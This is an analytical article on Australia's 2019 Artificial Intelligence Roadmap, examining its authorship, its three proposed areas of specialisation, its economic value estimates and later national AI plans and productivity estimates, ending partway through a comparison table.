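# Australia's 2019 Artificial Intelligence Roadmap: Areas of Specialisation, Economic Estimates and Workforce Projections

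## Who wrote the roadmap, and for what purpose

Australia's Artificial Intelligence Roadmap is a report on how the country could develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Australian Government released it in November 2019. The report, *Artificial intelligence: Solving problems, growing the economy and improving our quality of life* (Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues, 2019), proposed three fields in which Australia could specialise, projected how many AI specialists industry would need by 2030, and listed seven conditions for wide adoption. Most of the team worked at Australia's national science agency, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), or at AlphaBeta, an economics consultancy. Data61, which CSIRO (2019) describes as its data science and digital arm, led the work. All sums below are in Australian dollars.

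### The 2018 Budget

The roadmap began as an item in the May 2018 federal Budget. The government set aside $29.9 million over four years for AI and machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. According to the trade magazine CIO's *Budget 2018* (2018), most of the money was to go through the Cooperative Research Centres program, which supports joint work by companies and researchers. Some would pay for PhD scholarships and school teaching.

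In the same measure, the government promised a technology roadmap, a standards framework and a national AI ethics framework. It said they were meant to identify opportunities for Australia and to "support the responsible development of these technologies" (Computerworld, 2018). The roadmap was to identify the opportunities and, in the Budget's wording, help plan investment "that improves our expertise and maintains our competitiveness" (Gizmodo Australia, 2018).

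Data61 prepared both the roadmap and the ethics paper. The government published the ethics paper for discussion in April 2019, seven months before the roadmap. This division of work probably explains why the roadmap covers harms so briefly. Its passages on trust and ethics together fill about a page and refer readers to the ethics paper for detail.

### The authors

Six of the roadmap's twelve authors came from Data61, five from AlphaBeta and one from the Queensland Government's Office of the Chief Entrepreneur. The lead author, Stefan Hajkowicz, was Data61's senior principal scientist for strategic foresight, the study of plausible futures. CSIRO Futures, CSIRO's advisory arm, is not credited. The federal industry department is not listed as an author either, although CSIRO's web page for the roadmap names it as co-developer.

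AlphaBeta's role matters when assessing the roadmap's economic claims. Hajkowicz and colleagues repeatedly cite the firm's work, including a study with Data61 on the value of digital technology, one with Google on retraining and one for the technology industry group DIGI. The economic research that appears to come from outside is often earlier work by the authors' own employers.

One of the five AlphaBeta authors was the economist Andrew Charlton. He worked as a managing director at the consultancy Accenture and won the seat of Parramatta at the 2022 election, according to *Information Age*, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He became Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy on 13 May 2025, according to the Australian Government's page *About Assistant Minister Charlton*, and now shares ministerial responsibility for national AI policy. He is also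 Cabinet Secretary.

### The evidence they gathered

Hundreds of people attended the team's workshops in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth. A steering committee from industry, government and community organisations guided the research. Hajkowicz and colleagues thank both groups but do not name the committee's members. They also do not report what the workshops concluded or whether they changed the text.

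The roadmap names eight peer reviewers. Five held positions at Data61. Two were professors at the Queensland University of Technology, which built the weeding robot and the reef-protection robot that the roadmap presents as examples of Australian skill. The eighth came from the Australian Council of Learned Academies. The reviewers were well qualified, but they were less independent than the term "peer review" usually implies.

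The roadmap also counts 285 applications of AI in Australia: 152 by companies, 93 by governments and 40 by research organisations. This is decent evidence that many kinds of organisation were already trying the technology in 2019, but little evidence of how much they gained from it. The roadmap includes neither the full list nor a rule for what counted as an application, so a small pilot project could count the same as a fleet of driverless mining trucks.

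Their survey covered 72 AI start-ups, of which 84% (about 60 firms) said they were adapting or developing novel algorithms rather than only using ready-made toolkits. These answers were self-reported, and "adapting" can cover fairly routine work. The firms said their difficulties included finding skilled staff, raising money, reaching markets and overcoming the caution of established industries.

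The roadmap cites an annual survey, Startup Muster, that recorded 1,465 Australian start-ups in 2018, 21% of which considered AI relevant to their products. That would be about 308 firms, so the roadmap team's own survey may have reached a quarter of them, if the two surveys used the same definition of an AI company. The roadmap reports the trend inconsistently. In its opening list of facts, the 21% is given as an increase of 6% from 2017, but in the body text it is given as an increase from 6%, which would mean the share more than tripled in a year.

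### Launch and official status

Karen Andrews, then Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, launched the 68-page roadmap in Canberra on a Friday, iTnews reported in *Data61's new roadmap touts AI as national panacea*. CSIRO dated its news release Monday 18 November 2019, which suggests the launch was on the 15th. Andrews said that AI "will mean more jobs, not less" and called it crucial to the government's target of 1.25 million new jobs by 2024. The roadmap does not calculate AI's net effect on Australian employment.

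The roadmap was launched by a minister, but it was advice rather than government policy. Its stated purpose was to "inform the Australian Government's consideration of potential directions" and to start a national discussion. It committed no money, set no targets and assigned no tasks to agencies. Even its central recommendation was only that the government "could consider leading the coordination" of a specialisation strategy. The authors called the chapter "Possible AI Specialisations for Australia" an early analysis, and expected to refine the choice as they learned more about Australian capability. CSIRO's release was less guarded, with Hajkowicz describing specialisation as the key to the country's AI future.

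The lack of money stands out because the roadmap emphasised spending elsewhere so heavily. It reported that 14 advanced economies had announced $86 billion in AI programs within a few years, an average of about $6.1 billion each. For Australia it listed $29.9 million from the Budget, $19 million from CSIRO, $7.1 million from South Australia and $3 million from Queensland, a total of $59 million, or roughly a hundredth of that average.

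The comparison is rough because the $86 billion includes some private money, the roadmap does not break it down by country, and several of the countries it discusses have far larger economies than Australia's. The Australian list also leaves out ordinary research grants, which the roadmap puts at $243 million since 2010 for projects in AI and image processing. Even so, the gap is wide enough that it would remain after large corrections. Information Age (2018) had already carried the same complaint at the time of the Budget, citing South Korea, the United Kingdom, France, India and China as examples of bigger spenders.

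### The national plans that followed

Governments adopted national AI plans of their own after 2019:

- **AI Action Plan (2021).** Treasurer Josh Frydenberg confirmed it in that year's Budget as part of a digital economy strategy, and its aims, as reported in ChannelNews' *Budget*, were to drive business adoption of AI and to train specialists.
- **National AI Plan (2 December 2025).** The ministers responsible, Charlton and Ayres, in *National AI Plan*, gave it three goals: capturing the opportunities of AI, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe.
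- **Australian Standards for AI (announced 15 July 2026).** Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, promised legally binding rules for large data centres, with legislation expected in early 2027, and set up an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department.

The 2025 plan came with $29.9 million for a new AI Safety Institute. The 2018 Budget measure was for the same amount, but the two are separate commitments.

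The 2026 standards are narrower than a national plan, since they mostly concern data centres, energy, water and copyright. But in *Australian AI Update* (2026), the law firm White & Case called the announcement a significant shift from voluntary instruments such as the 2019 AI Ethics Principles. On 24 November 2026, Dynamic Business reported in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* that a parliamentary committee had delivered its final report on AI, with proposals that include a new safety regulator. The government will decide whether to adopt these recommendations.

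### Terms the roadmap relies on

Hajkowicz and colleagues define AI as a group of related technologies that solve problems and perform tasks towards set objectives without explicit human guidance. In the executive summary, they soften this to say that AI works without such guidance "in some cases". The looser version fits their examples better, because they count expert systems as AI. These systems work from a stored base of facts and rules meant to capture human expertise, which on a literal reading is explicit guidance. Most of their examples are robots, sensors and programs that classify images, which shows the document's age. They wrote three years before the release of ChatGPT and mention software that generates realistic content only in passing.

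A **general-purpose technology** is one that almost every industry can use and that changes how those industries work. The roadmap compares AI to electricity, as did the Australian Government (2026) in its response to a Senate inquiry. This comparison creates a tension within the roadmap, because it supports broad adoption at least as much as specialisation. If AI resembles electricity, most of the benefit should come from ordinary firms across the economy adopting it, and a country can gain a great deal without leading in any one application.

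Productivity measures how efficiently an economy turns inputs, such as labour and machinery, into output. A mine becomes more productive if it moves more ore with the same trucks and crew, but not if it needs twice the trucks and crew to move twice as much. The Artificial Intelligence Roadmap reports that Australian productivity growth over the previous ten years was about half its 30-year average, and offers AI as a possible remedy.

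In economics, a country has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other products to make it than other countries do. Suppose a team in a large country can build either ten hospital systems or five mining systems in a year, while a team in a small country can build two or four. The large country is better at both, but it gives up two hospital systems for each mining system, while the small country gives up only half of one. The small country therefore does best to build mining systems and trade for hospital systems. A list of excellent laboratories cannot establish comparative advantage, because it doesn't show what a country gives up relative to others. The roadmap often uses the term more loosely, to mean existing strengths.

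The roadmap contains both forecasts and scenarios, and does not always mark which is which. A forecast states what its author expects to happen, and events can prove it wrong. A scenario works out what would follow from certain assumptions, so it should be judged on whether those assumptions are reasonable. The roadmap cites a forecast that Australia's information and communications technology workforce would reach 758,700 by 2023, which anyone can now check. The upper end of its own projection for AI specialists is five times the lower end, because of uncertainty about how far the science would advance and how quickly industry would adopt it. One chart shows economic growth by decade since the 1960s and ends with a column for the 2020s, labelled "AI Enabled", that holds only question marks, so it is neither a forecast nor a scenario.

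### The argument in outline

Hajkowicz and colleagues argue that growth has slowed in Australia and other rich countries, and that AI could help restore it by raising productivity in nearly every industry. Other governments are already investing heavily. Australia has strong research groups and companies, but they are scattered. Hajkowicz and colleagues think the country would get more from them by concentrating on a few fields where it has existing strengths, serious problems of its own to solve and a chance to export the solutions. They judge that health, infrastructure and natural resources meet these criteria. Publicly set research missions and networks of existing institutions could support the effort, and they want to leave room for unplanned discoveries. They say none of this will work without trained people, usable data, public trust and other foundations. If all this comes together,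 they expect experiments to lead to new skills, then higher productivity, and finally new export industries by about 2030. The dollar figures they cite are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover either AI worldwide or all digital technology in Australia. The case for specialising depends mainly on whether the three fields meet the criteria.

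## The three areas in which Australia was to specialise

The roadmap's main proposal was for Australia to concentrate its AI effort on three fields: health, ageing and disability; cities, towns and infrastructure; and natural resources and environment. Hajkowicz and colleagues chose fields where Australia was already strong, the problem at home was large, and there was demand abroad for the solution.

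These tests are sensible, but readers cannot check how the team applied them because the roadmap contains no scores or list of rejected fields. It also does not explain why it left out finance, education and defence, which might have passed.

### Health, ageing and disability

Australia has a clear domestic problem in health and aged care. It spent $181 billion on health in 2016/17, or more than $7,400 a person, and real spending was growing by 4.7% a year, faster than incomes. The median wait for a place in residential aged care rose from 84 days in 2016 to 121 days in 2018. It is less clear how much of the problem AI could fix, since long waits, for example, may come from a shortage of beds.

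Hajkowicz and colleagues rely on examples as evidence of Australian strength. They give most praise to the bionic eye, a retinal implant that works with sensors built into a pair of glasses and can restore some sight. They also name Saluda Medical, whose technology measures how nerves in the spine respond to electrical stimulation, so that doctors can treat chronic pain more precisely. Both are medical devices in which AI is one component, so they show that Australia is good at medical devices, but not necessarily at AI for health. The roadmap also doesn't compare Australian medical AI with that of other countries, which it would need to do to support a claim of comparative advantage.

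Export demand is the least doubtful part of the case for specialising in health. The world spent $10.6 trillion on healthcare in 2015, and the share of people over 60 is expected to rise from 13% in 2017 to 21% by 2050.

### Cities, towns and infrastructure

In 2018, 1,137 people died on Australian roads. Crashes cost an estimated $27 billion a year, and congestion cost another $16.5 billion in 2015.

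However, Australia could import much of the technology that prevents crashes, so its road safety problem may not create an opening for a local industry. The roadmap's best safety evidence comes from the United States, where cars with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 56% fewer front-to-rear crashes causing injury. Carmakers build those systems, and Hajkowicz and colleagues accept that South Korea, Germany and the United States lead in automated cars.

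The Artificial Intelligence Roadmap identifies a better opportunity in the links between vehicles and roads. V2X technology lets vehicles exchange data with each other and with traffic signals. Cohda Wireless, an Adelaide company, supplied equipment or software for over 60% of the world's V2X trials, which is an impressive share, though it doesn't measure the company's share of sales.

The Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System (SCATS), which coordinates traffic lights across a city, is stronger evidence because it already had customers abroad and had reached 27 countries. It had been in use for 40 years, so this strength long predates modern machine learning. The roadmap's estimated savings from smart traffic lights, such as a 25% cut in travel time, come from an article about a different system, in Pittsburgh.

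The list of urban strengths also includes Rio Tinto's automated iron ore train, which suggests the team was short of urban examples.

### Natural resources and environment

This area has the best evidence of existing strength, and the technology suits its problems well. The median Australian farmer was 56, which is 17 years older than the average worker, and the farm workforce had shrunk from 356,000 to 333,000 in a decade. Workers in farming, forestry and fishing died on the job at eight times the national rate. Robots can do jobs that farmers struggle to fill, and can keep workers away from danger.

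AgBot II, a solar-powered robot from the Queensland University of Technology, detects weeds and removes them mechanically. Mechanical removal is useful because 25 weed species in Australia's cropping regions had become resistant to herbicides. The roadmap says the robot could save farmers $1.3 billion a year, but this figure comes from the university that built it, and the roadmap reports no sales.

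Mining was much further along. In the Pilbara region of Western Australia, Fortescue operated 112 driverless trucks and reported a 30% productivity gain. Rio Tinto had 140 automated trucks, and BHP had 50 at a single mine. This is large-scale commercial use, but operating driverless trucks well does not mean a company has any to sell. CSIRO's system for automating longwall coal mining is a clearer example of an export product, since five global mining companies had licensed it.

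### The export figures and AlphaBeta's list

The roadmap's export figures cover sales by all countries' firms, and it does not estimate Australia's share. For example, it estimates that the market for "precision healthcare", which uses connected health data to tailor monitoring and treatment, will be worth $140–190 billion worldwide by 2028. If Australian firms won a hypothetical 1% of that market, they would earn $1.4–1.9 billion.

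The estimate comes from AlphaBeta's *Digital Innovation* (2018), a report for Data61 that is also the source of the roadmap's $315 billion figure. AlphaBeta picked eight digital opportunities from what it called a much longer list, judging them on their size or regional importance, whether the technology would be ready within a decade, and how well they matched Australian strengths. The table compares its choices with the roadmap's areas.

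| AlphaBeta's opportunity | World market, 2028 | Asia-Pacific market, 2028 | Matching roadmap area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision healthcare | $140–190 billion | $30–50 billion | Health |
| Digital agriculture | $25–60 billion | $10–25 billion | Natural resources |
| Smart exploration and production | $25–40 billion | $5–15 billion | Natural resources |
| Data-driven urban management | $20–30 billion | $5–10 billion | Cities |
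| Cyber-physical security | $30–40 billion | $10–15 billion | Cities |
| Supply chain integrity | $30–45 billion | $10–15 billion | None |
| Proactive government | $25–40 billion | $5–10 billion | None |
| Legal informatics | $25–40 billion | $10–15 billion | None |

Hajkowicz and colleagues reuse this list's market estimates for health and cities, but do not say that they derived their areas from it. They leave out its estimates for agriculture and mining, so the area with the strongest evidence of capability has no comparable market figure. Instead, they cite the $90 billion in revenue of Australia's mining equipment and services sector, a figure from the industry body Austmine that covers far more than AI.

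The three tests do not obviously explain why three of the eight opportunities dropped out. Data61 had already begun work on supply chains. Its first national challenge, which CSIRO announced in 2018, was to trace the origin of cherries, rock lobsters, abalone and citrus to reduce food fraud. AlphaBeta also rated Australian research in computational law among the best in the world.

AlphaBeta was more open than the roadmap about obstacles to exporting. It noted that some farm technology may not transfer to most of Asia, where the climate and crops are very different from Australia's. It named Singapore as a capable competitor in urban management and found that many mining companies were reluctant to pay for new technology. Each of these obstacles would reduce the share of the market that Australian firms could win.

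### Does specialising pay?

Hajkowicz and colleagues write that there is "much evidence" that technological specialisation raises economic growth, and cite two studies. One covered 20 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) from 1975 to 1990 and found that countries with more specialised technology tended to grow faster. The other covered the European Union from 1969 to 1998 and found that specialising in research-intensive industries, especially the most advanced ones, contributed significantly to a country's economic growth.

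This evidence is relevant but supports a narrower claim than the roadmap needs. As quoted, the studies concern how specialised countries were, not whether governments can choose a good specialisation in advance. The European result also depends on what a country specialises in. Both periods ended decades before the current wave of AI, which nearly every industry can use.

The roadmap's two case studies point in different directions:

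- **Pittsburgh** was one of the largest steel regions in the United States until prices fell in the 1970s and 1980s and most of its mills closed. According to the roadmap, the US Government responded with a strategy of specialising in steel technology, and by 2010 the city had ten steel research centres. Hajkowicz and colleagues credit specialisation with the growth that followed, but they cite no source, and ten research centres seem too few to revive a city's economy. Specialising in steel had also left the city exposed in the first place.
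- **Cambridge**, in England, had over 1,200 high-tech firms employing 36,000 people by 2000. The roadmap presents it as an industry that emerged without central direction, around a university that let its academics pursue their own interests. It is better documented than the Pittsburgh case, and it is an argument for funding good researchers and leaving them alone.

The roadmap calls unplanned growth "extremely effective" and says the most significant risk of specialising is choosing the wrong field, since demand can change and competitors can appear. In response, it proposes a strategy that is "targeted, adaptive and balanced", but it does not say what evidence should lead the government to drop an area.

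In practice, the breadth of the three areas provides most of the protection against choosing wrongly. They cover hospitals, disability support, roads, power grids, farms, mines and the Great Barrier Reef. Larry Marshall, then CSIRO's chief executive, said at the launch that "we simply can't do everything", as Riley reported in *AI roadmap points to co-creation*, but a list this broad rules out fairly little. It also gives up much of the concentration that was supposed to make specialisation worthwhile.

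### Missions and ecosystems

The roadmap pairs specialisation with two other strategies. One is mission-directed research, which starts from a public goal with a measurable result and brings together whoever can help reach it. The roadmap's main example is a British mission to use AI and other innovations against chronic disease by 2030. The UK government estimated that this could lead to 50,000 more people having their cancer diagnosed early and 20,000 fewer deaths within five years of diagnosis. Hajkowicz and colleagues suggest Australia could set a similar target for early cancer diagnosis, but they do not propose a number or a date.

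Missions could supply the focus that the three areas lack. A funding agency could use a target for early cancer diagnosis to decide which projects to reject, but "health" is too broad for that. However, someone must be able to direct money towards a mission. AlphaBeta found that almost 90% of Australia's public spending on research and development went through indirect channels such as tax incentives, which leave the government little say over what the money supports.

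A business ecosystem is a network of organisations that depend on each other, such as a manufacturer with its suppliers and customers. The idea came from a 1993 article by James Moore about Apple. Australia's existing universities, companies and agencies could work together in this way without a new central institute, which suits a country whose expertise is scattered. The supporting evidence is thin. Hajkowicz and colleagues point to the later growth of Apple, Google and other companies that used ecosystem models, but don't show that the models caused it.

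### What happened to the three areas

At the launch, Riley reported that CSIRO had invested $19 million in AI projects in the three areas. CSIRO (2018) had announced the money a year before the roadmap, with five targets that did not include cities: food, health, energy and resources, the environment, and security.

In 2023, a follow-up report for the National AI Centre, a government body that promotes AI adoption, identified 31 potential opportunity areas, including livestock, medical technology and horticulture (CSIRO, 2023). The report had the same lead author as the roadmap, so it may be the refinement that the team had promised, although going from three areas to 31 makes it harder to concentrate effort. When the Australian Government began work on a national AI capability plan in December 2024, it included exploring "new areas of comparative advantage" among the plan's tasks, so it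 evidently did not regard the choice of areas as settled.

The 2025 National AI Plan retains parts of the original choice. In their foreword, Charlton and Ayres say that AI should help close service gaps in health, disability and aged care, which closely matches the roadmap's health area. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *A New Era for AI Governance in Australia*, expects the government to support AI in health, education, agriculture, resources and public administration. That list includes two of the roadmap's areas but not cities. CSIRO's *Our AI capabilities and projects* still describes the roadmap as setting out priority areas for national investment.

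Austrade, the government's trade promotion agency, also left cities out of *Unlocking potential with Australian AI*, a guide for foreign buyers that Hajkowicz co-wrote in November 2025. The guide's headings cover mining and energy, agriculture, health, creative media, and law and finance. It therefore brings back legal technology, which AlphaBeta had recommended but the roadmap had omitted.

None of the guide's six company case studies features an organisation that the roadmap had named in its chapter on specialisation. That does not mean the earlier examples failed, but it does show how hard it is to pick winners from a list of promising projects. The later record of each area is mixed:

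- **Health.** The guide features Harrison.ai, whose software helps doctors read chest X-rays and brain scans and has regulatory clearance in 40 countries. Another Australian company, Heidi Health, launched a tool in 2024 that writes up medical consultations. It was handling more than a million a week by March 2025, according to the National AI Centre's *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2025). The roadmap was right about the field, but these products are software for everyday clinical work, quite unlike the bionic eye.
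- **Natural resources.** SwarmFarm Robotics, which farmers founded in Queensland, has deployed over 200 robots in Australia and the United States, according to Austrade. They do similar work to AgBot II, including precision spraying. Rio Tinto's automation system now covers 98% of its mining sites, and the company reports that it halved the most serious class of safety incidents.
- **Cities.** The clearest progress is in Rio Tinto's rail network, which the National AI Centre calls the world's largest robotic rail operation. It carries ore, so it is weak support for a specialisation in cities.

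### Firms, research and patents in 2025

The National AI Centre's 2025 report is broader, though Hajkowicz also co-wrote it. It covers 1,533 companies that describe themselves as developing or adopting AI. The sample is not statistically representative, and companies have reasons to exaggerate their use of AI.

Australia's traditional industries are important customers for AI, but most of the country's AI developers work in other areas. Among the 412 listed companies, most of which use AI rather than develop it, the largest groups were energy, raw materials and utilities (82) and healthcare (77). The 1,121 private companies do more of the development. Of these, 494 worked on business processes and 346 on computing infrastructure, compared with 184 in healthcare, 77 in energy and raw materials, and 49 in agriculture. A company could count in more than one group.

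One district of Perth is an exception. Of its 29 AI companies, 17 worked on energy and resources. The National AI Centre reports that this cluster formed in response to demand from mining companies and has links with similar centres in Canada, Chile and South Africa. This looks like real specialisation, and it grew mainly because customers were nearby.

The report also measures specialisation in patents, using a ratio that compares how heavily Australian inventors in an industry use AI with how heavily their counterparts worldwide use it. A score of 1 is the world average. Specialised construction, which includes site preparation and electrical work, scored highest at 1.90. This gives some support to the roadmap's choice of cities and infrastructure, even though the export guide dropped that area. Chemicals scored 1.38 and computers and electronics 0.99.

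Veterinary science ranked highest for research papers, at 1.80. This result may be unreliable because the report says it included only fields with at least 1,000 AI publications, yet the veterinary subfields it lists total just 306.

Australia's larger weakness is turning research into products. From 2015 to 2024, it produced 2.3% of the world's AI research papers but only 0.18% of the world's AI patents. Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms can sell software without patenting it. Export sales would be a better test of the roadmap's argument, but Austrade's guide gives no export values by sector.

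### Do models built abroad weaken the case?

The roadmap predates the spread of foundation models, large general-purpose systems that other companies can adapt. Australia has none comparable to those of OpenAI or Google, and the National AI Centre reports that much of the country's AI industry increasingly depends on models built and run overseas.

The case for specialising by sector may be weaker if one foreign model can summarise a medical record, review a contract and answer a farmer's questions. An Australian company would then have less to gain from building a separate tool for each task, because its competitors can use the same model and its supplier can raise prices or launch a rival product. Many Australian firms are in general business services, which also suggests that many founders see better prospects outside the roadmap's areas.

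The National AI Centre draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that Australia should aim to lead in applications suited to its economic strengths rather than compete directly in general-purpose AI. Its summary describes the country as a developed "AI-taker" and a developing "AI-maker", meaning that it adopts foreign technology widely while building its own in selected fields. On this view, cheap access to powerful models makes local data and expertise more valuable, because competitors lack them. Harrison.ai, for example, has built its own foundation model for reading X-rays, and Austrade reports that more than 150 radiologists contributed to the training data.

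Both arguments are probably right about different products. A better general model does not give a foreign company access to a mine, a fleet of farm robots or regulatory approval for a medical device, so Australian firms that have these should keep an advantage. Tools that mainly read and write text are much more exposed to competition from general models. Heidi Health's rapid growth shows that such a tool can succeed, but it may struggle to keep customers if general models can do the same job. The case for specialising is therefore strongest in mining, agriculture and medical imaging, and weaker for the many services in the roadmap's three areas that consist mostly of paperwork.

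## What the roadmap says AI is worth

In the roadmap's list of quick facts, Hajkowicz and colleagues say that digital technologies, "including AI", could be worth $315 billion to Australia by 2028, and that AI could be worth $22.17 trillion to the world economy by 2030. They do not estimate what AI alone would be worth to Australia by 2030.

### The global figure

The $22.17 trillion is an estimate of US$15.7 trillion by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, converted at about 1.41 Australian dollars to the US dollar. PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) describes the method.

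PwC built a model of the world economy with seven regions and seven sectors, in which households, firms and governments trade with each other. In its baseline, world gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced in a year, grew from US$75 trillion in 2016 to US$114 trillion in 2030. PwC then added two effects of AI. Firms would become more productive, and consumers would buy more because products would be better, more personalised and quicker to use. Together these effects raised GDP in 2030 to as much as 14% above the baseline, and the US$15.7 trillion is that difference, for that year alone and in 2016 prices.

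The consumer effect makes up US$9.1 trillion of the total and has the weaker evidence behind it. PwC's specialists scored products from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how much time AI could save the customer, and its economists turned the scores into inputs for the model. They found product quality the hardest to convert, because there was little research to draw on. Cutting the quality effect by 35% lowered the total only to US$15.2 trillion, while delaying adoption by ten years lowered it to US$11.2 trillion. They did not test a case in which AI raises firms' productivity much less than they expected.

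PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* describes the result as the potential "size of the economic prize" rather than a growth forecast, for two reasons. Financial crises, trade disputes and other shocks could offset AI's effect or add to it. The baseline also assumes that technology keeps improving at its historical rate, so it may already include some of the gain from AI.

The gains are also uneven. PwC expected China's GDP to be 26.1% above the baseline and North America's 14.5%, and the two together account for almost 70% of the world's total gain. Australia falls in a group called "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets", where the gain is 5.6%, or US$1.2 trillion. This group includes many much poorer countries where PwC expected slow adoption, so applying 5.6% to Australia's 2019 GDP of about $1.85 trillion, which gives roughly $100 billion a year, does not produce a usable estimate.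 PwC's figure of 10.4% for developed Asia may be a closer match.

### How AlphaBeta reached $315 billion

The $315 billion comes from AlphaBeta's 2018 report for Data61, so it was produced by the organisations that wrote the roadmap. AlphaBeta first estimated that digital innovation had contributed 7.4% to GDP in Australia and 11.2% in advanced economies between 2000 and 2018. It then assumed that Australia would gradually close this gap by 2028, and added up the extra GDP over the ten years.

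The total therefore comes from the catch-up assumption. AlphaBeta made no separate estimate for AI, and its definition of digital innovation also covers personal computers, software and internet connections. The comparison starts in 2000, so AI can have had little influence on it.

Most of the gap reflects the size of Australia's technology sector rather than how well Australian firms use technology. Of the 3.8 percentage points, 1.9 come from Australia's smaller domestic digital industries and 0.6 from its lower digital exports. Only 1.3 points come from investment in digital equipment and the productivity gains that go with it. To close the whole gap, Australia would need a much larger technology sector, and it may have good reasons for having a small one. AlphaBeta notes that the country's investment probably goes more into mining trucks, construction equipment and railways to ports.

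The $315 billion is also a gross figure. AlphaBeta did not subtract the activity that digital technology would displace, so the net gain to the country would be smaller. If a software company hires an engineer from a mine, for example, a gross figure includes what the engineer produces at the software company but does not subtract what the mine loses.

Finally, the figure is a net present value, which converts future sums into a single value today. AlphaBeta used a discount rate of 10% a year, so $100 of extra GDP in ten years' time counts as about $39. Discounting lowers the total, while the gross method raises it.

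A simple calculation shows how these assumptions produce a figure of this size. It is an illustration and not AlphaBeta's own working. Suppose that GDP starts at $1.85 trillion and grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The starting value follows from AlphaBeta's *Australia's Digital Opportunity* (2019), in which a technology sector worth $122 billion makes up 6.6% of GDP. If the 3.8-point gap closes evenly over ten years, the gain is 0.38% of GDP in the first year, 0.76% in the second and 3.8% in the tenth. With *t* as the year, the discounted total is:

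Sum from *t* = 1 to 10 of 0.0038 × *t* × $1.85 trillion × (1.05 ÷ 1.10)^*t* ≈ **$281 billion**

Without discounting, the same gains add up to about $548 billion. The gain in the tenth year alone is about $115 billion, which discounting reduces to $44 billion. A discount rate of 5% would give a total of $387 billion. None of the formula's inputs depend on what AI can do. If Australia closed only half the gap, all these figures would halve.

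### Other figures in the roadmap

The roadmap is inconsistent about the period the $315 billion covers. Its quick facts give the value "by 2028", which sounds like an annual amount, while a later passage on careers describes it as extra value over 2020–2030. AlphaBeta's own estimate covered the decade ending in 2028.

Larry Marshall's foreword to the roadmap gives another global figure for AI in 2030, $13 trillion, without a source. The roadmap's sums are in Australian dollars unless marked otherwise, so this is less than 60% of the $22.17 trillion given a few pages earlier. If Marshall meant US dollars, the figure would be about A$18.4 trillion, which is still lower.

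The roadmap probably makes a more serious mistake in using AlphaBeta's 2019 study for the industry group DIGI. Hajkowicz and colleagues write that Australia could boost its GDP by $207 billion a year if its technology sector grew on par with global leaders. AlphaBeta gives $207 billion as the potential value of the whole sector in 2030. The sector was already worth $122 billion, so the increase would be $85 billion.

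The roadmap's closest figure to a value for AI in Australia is an estimate from the consulting firm McKinsey of $30–60 billion by 2025 for automation technologies. Hajkowicz and colleagues call automation a subset of AI, but much automation uses no AI. The figure is part of an estimate of $140–250 billion for all digital technology. McKinsey's *Digital Australia* defines "digital" broadly enough to include customer-centred product design and agile working methods.

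### Later estimates for AI in Australia

More recent studies do try to value AI in Australia. Microsoft and Tech Council of Australia's *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023) estimates that generative AI could add $45 billion a year by 2030 if businesses adopt it slowly, $75 billion at a medium pace and $115 billion at a fast pace. The researchers reviewed the tasks in each occupation and judged that generative AI could automate 22% of working hours and assist with another 22%. About 70% of the estimated value comes from higher labour productivity, 20% from better quality and 10% from new products.

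Microsoft sells generative AI and the Tech Council represents technology companies, so both gain from high expectations. In a news release, the Tech Council of Australia (2024) announced that greater adoption "could contribute $115 billion to the economy", but did not mention that this top figure was an annual amount or that it came from the fastest scenario. The University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025) called for careful scrutiny of such claims because the companies have a commercial interest in shaping Australian regulation.

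The best-documented estimate is in the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). The Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, wrote the report at the Treasurer's request. Its estimate starts from work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of tasks AI could affect (20%), the share of those tasks where using it would be profitable (23%), and the productivity increase in the affected areas (11.5%). The result is a productivity gain of only 0.53% over ten years.

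The Commission thought this too pessimistic and changed two of the numbers:

- **Adoption.** It raised the share of exposed tasks where AI would be profitable from 23% to 70%, because computing costs are falling quickly and most firms can buy a ready-made product instead of building their own.
- **Productivity.** It raised the gain in affected areas from 11.5% to 16.4%, because AI can save on equipment and office space as well as labour. A programmer who works faster also gets more out of the same laptop.

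Multiplying 20% by 70% by 16.4% gives a 2.3% gain in multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The Commission converted this into a 4.3% rise in GDP and in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. On GDP of $2.67 trillion, that is $116 billion.

The Commission describes this as an extra $116 billion "over the next decade". It calculates the figure as 4.3% of one year's GDP, so $116 billion is how much higher annual output would be once the gains had arrived, although the wording sounds like a ten-year total. The combined benefit over many years would be far larger.

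The Commission published every step of its calculation, so readers can see how much the result depends on its judgement. For example, it assumed that half of all uses of AI would save capital as well as labour. If AI saved only labour, the same method would give about $80 billion. With a gain of 0.5%, close to Acemoglu's result, the Commission's figure is $26 billion. However, it acknowledges that most of the evidence on time savings comes from older AI models and that the gains are rising, so its estimate of time savings is probably too low. It considers 2.3% conservative and thinks a larger gain is likely.

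The newest estimate comes from the consulting firm EY. Its *AI productivity gains could deliver up to $116bn boost to Australia's economy* (August 2026) puts the gain at $95–116 billion by 2036, or 2.6–3.2% of GDP. EY modelled how productivity gains in occupations affect industries, investment and the whole economy. The range is much too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty, because the low and high scenarios assume productivity gains only 10% below and above the central case.

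PwC has also updated its global study. *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) looks ahead to 2035 and uses a baseline that excludes AI, which addresses one weakness of the earlier study. The 15 points are the best case. *On the brink of fourth industrial revolution*, by PwC's strategy consultancy Strategy&, estimates that this case would add about one percentage point a year to growth, similar to the first industrial revolution.

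| Estimate | Amount | What it covers | Annual or cumulative | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2018 | US$15.7 trillion | AI, world | Annual, in 2030 | PwC |
| AlphaBeta, 2018 | $315 billion | All digital technology, Australia | Ten-year total, discounted | Data61 |
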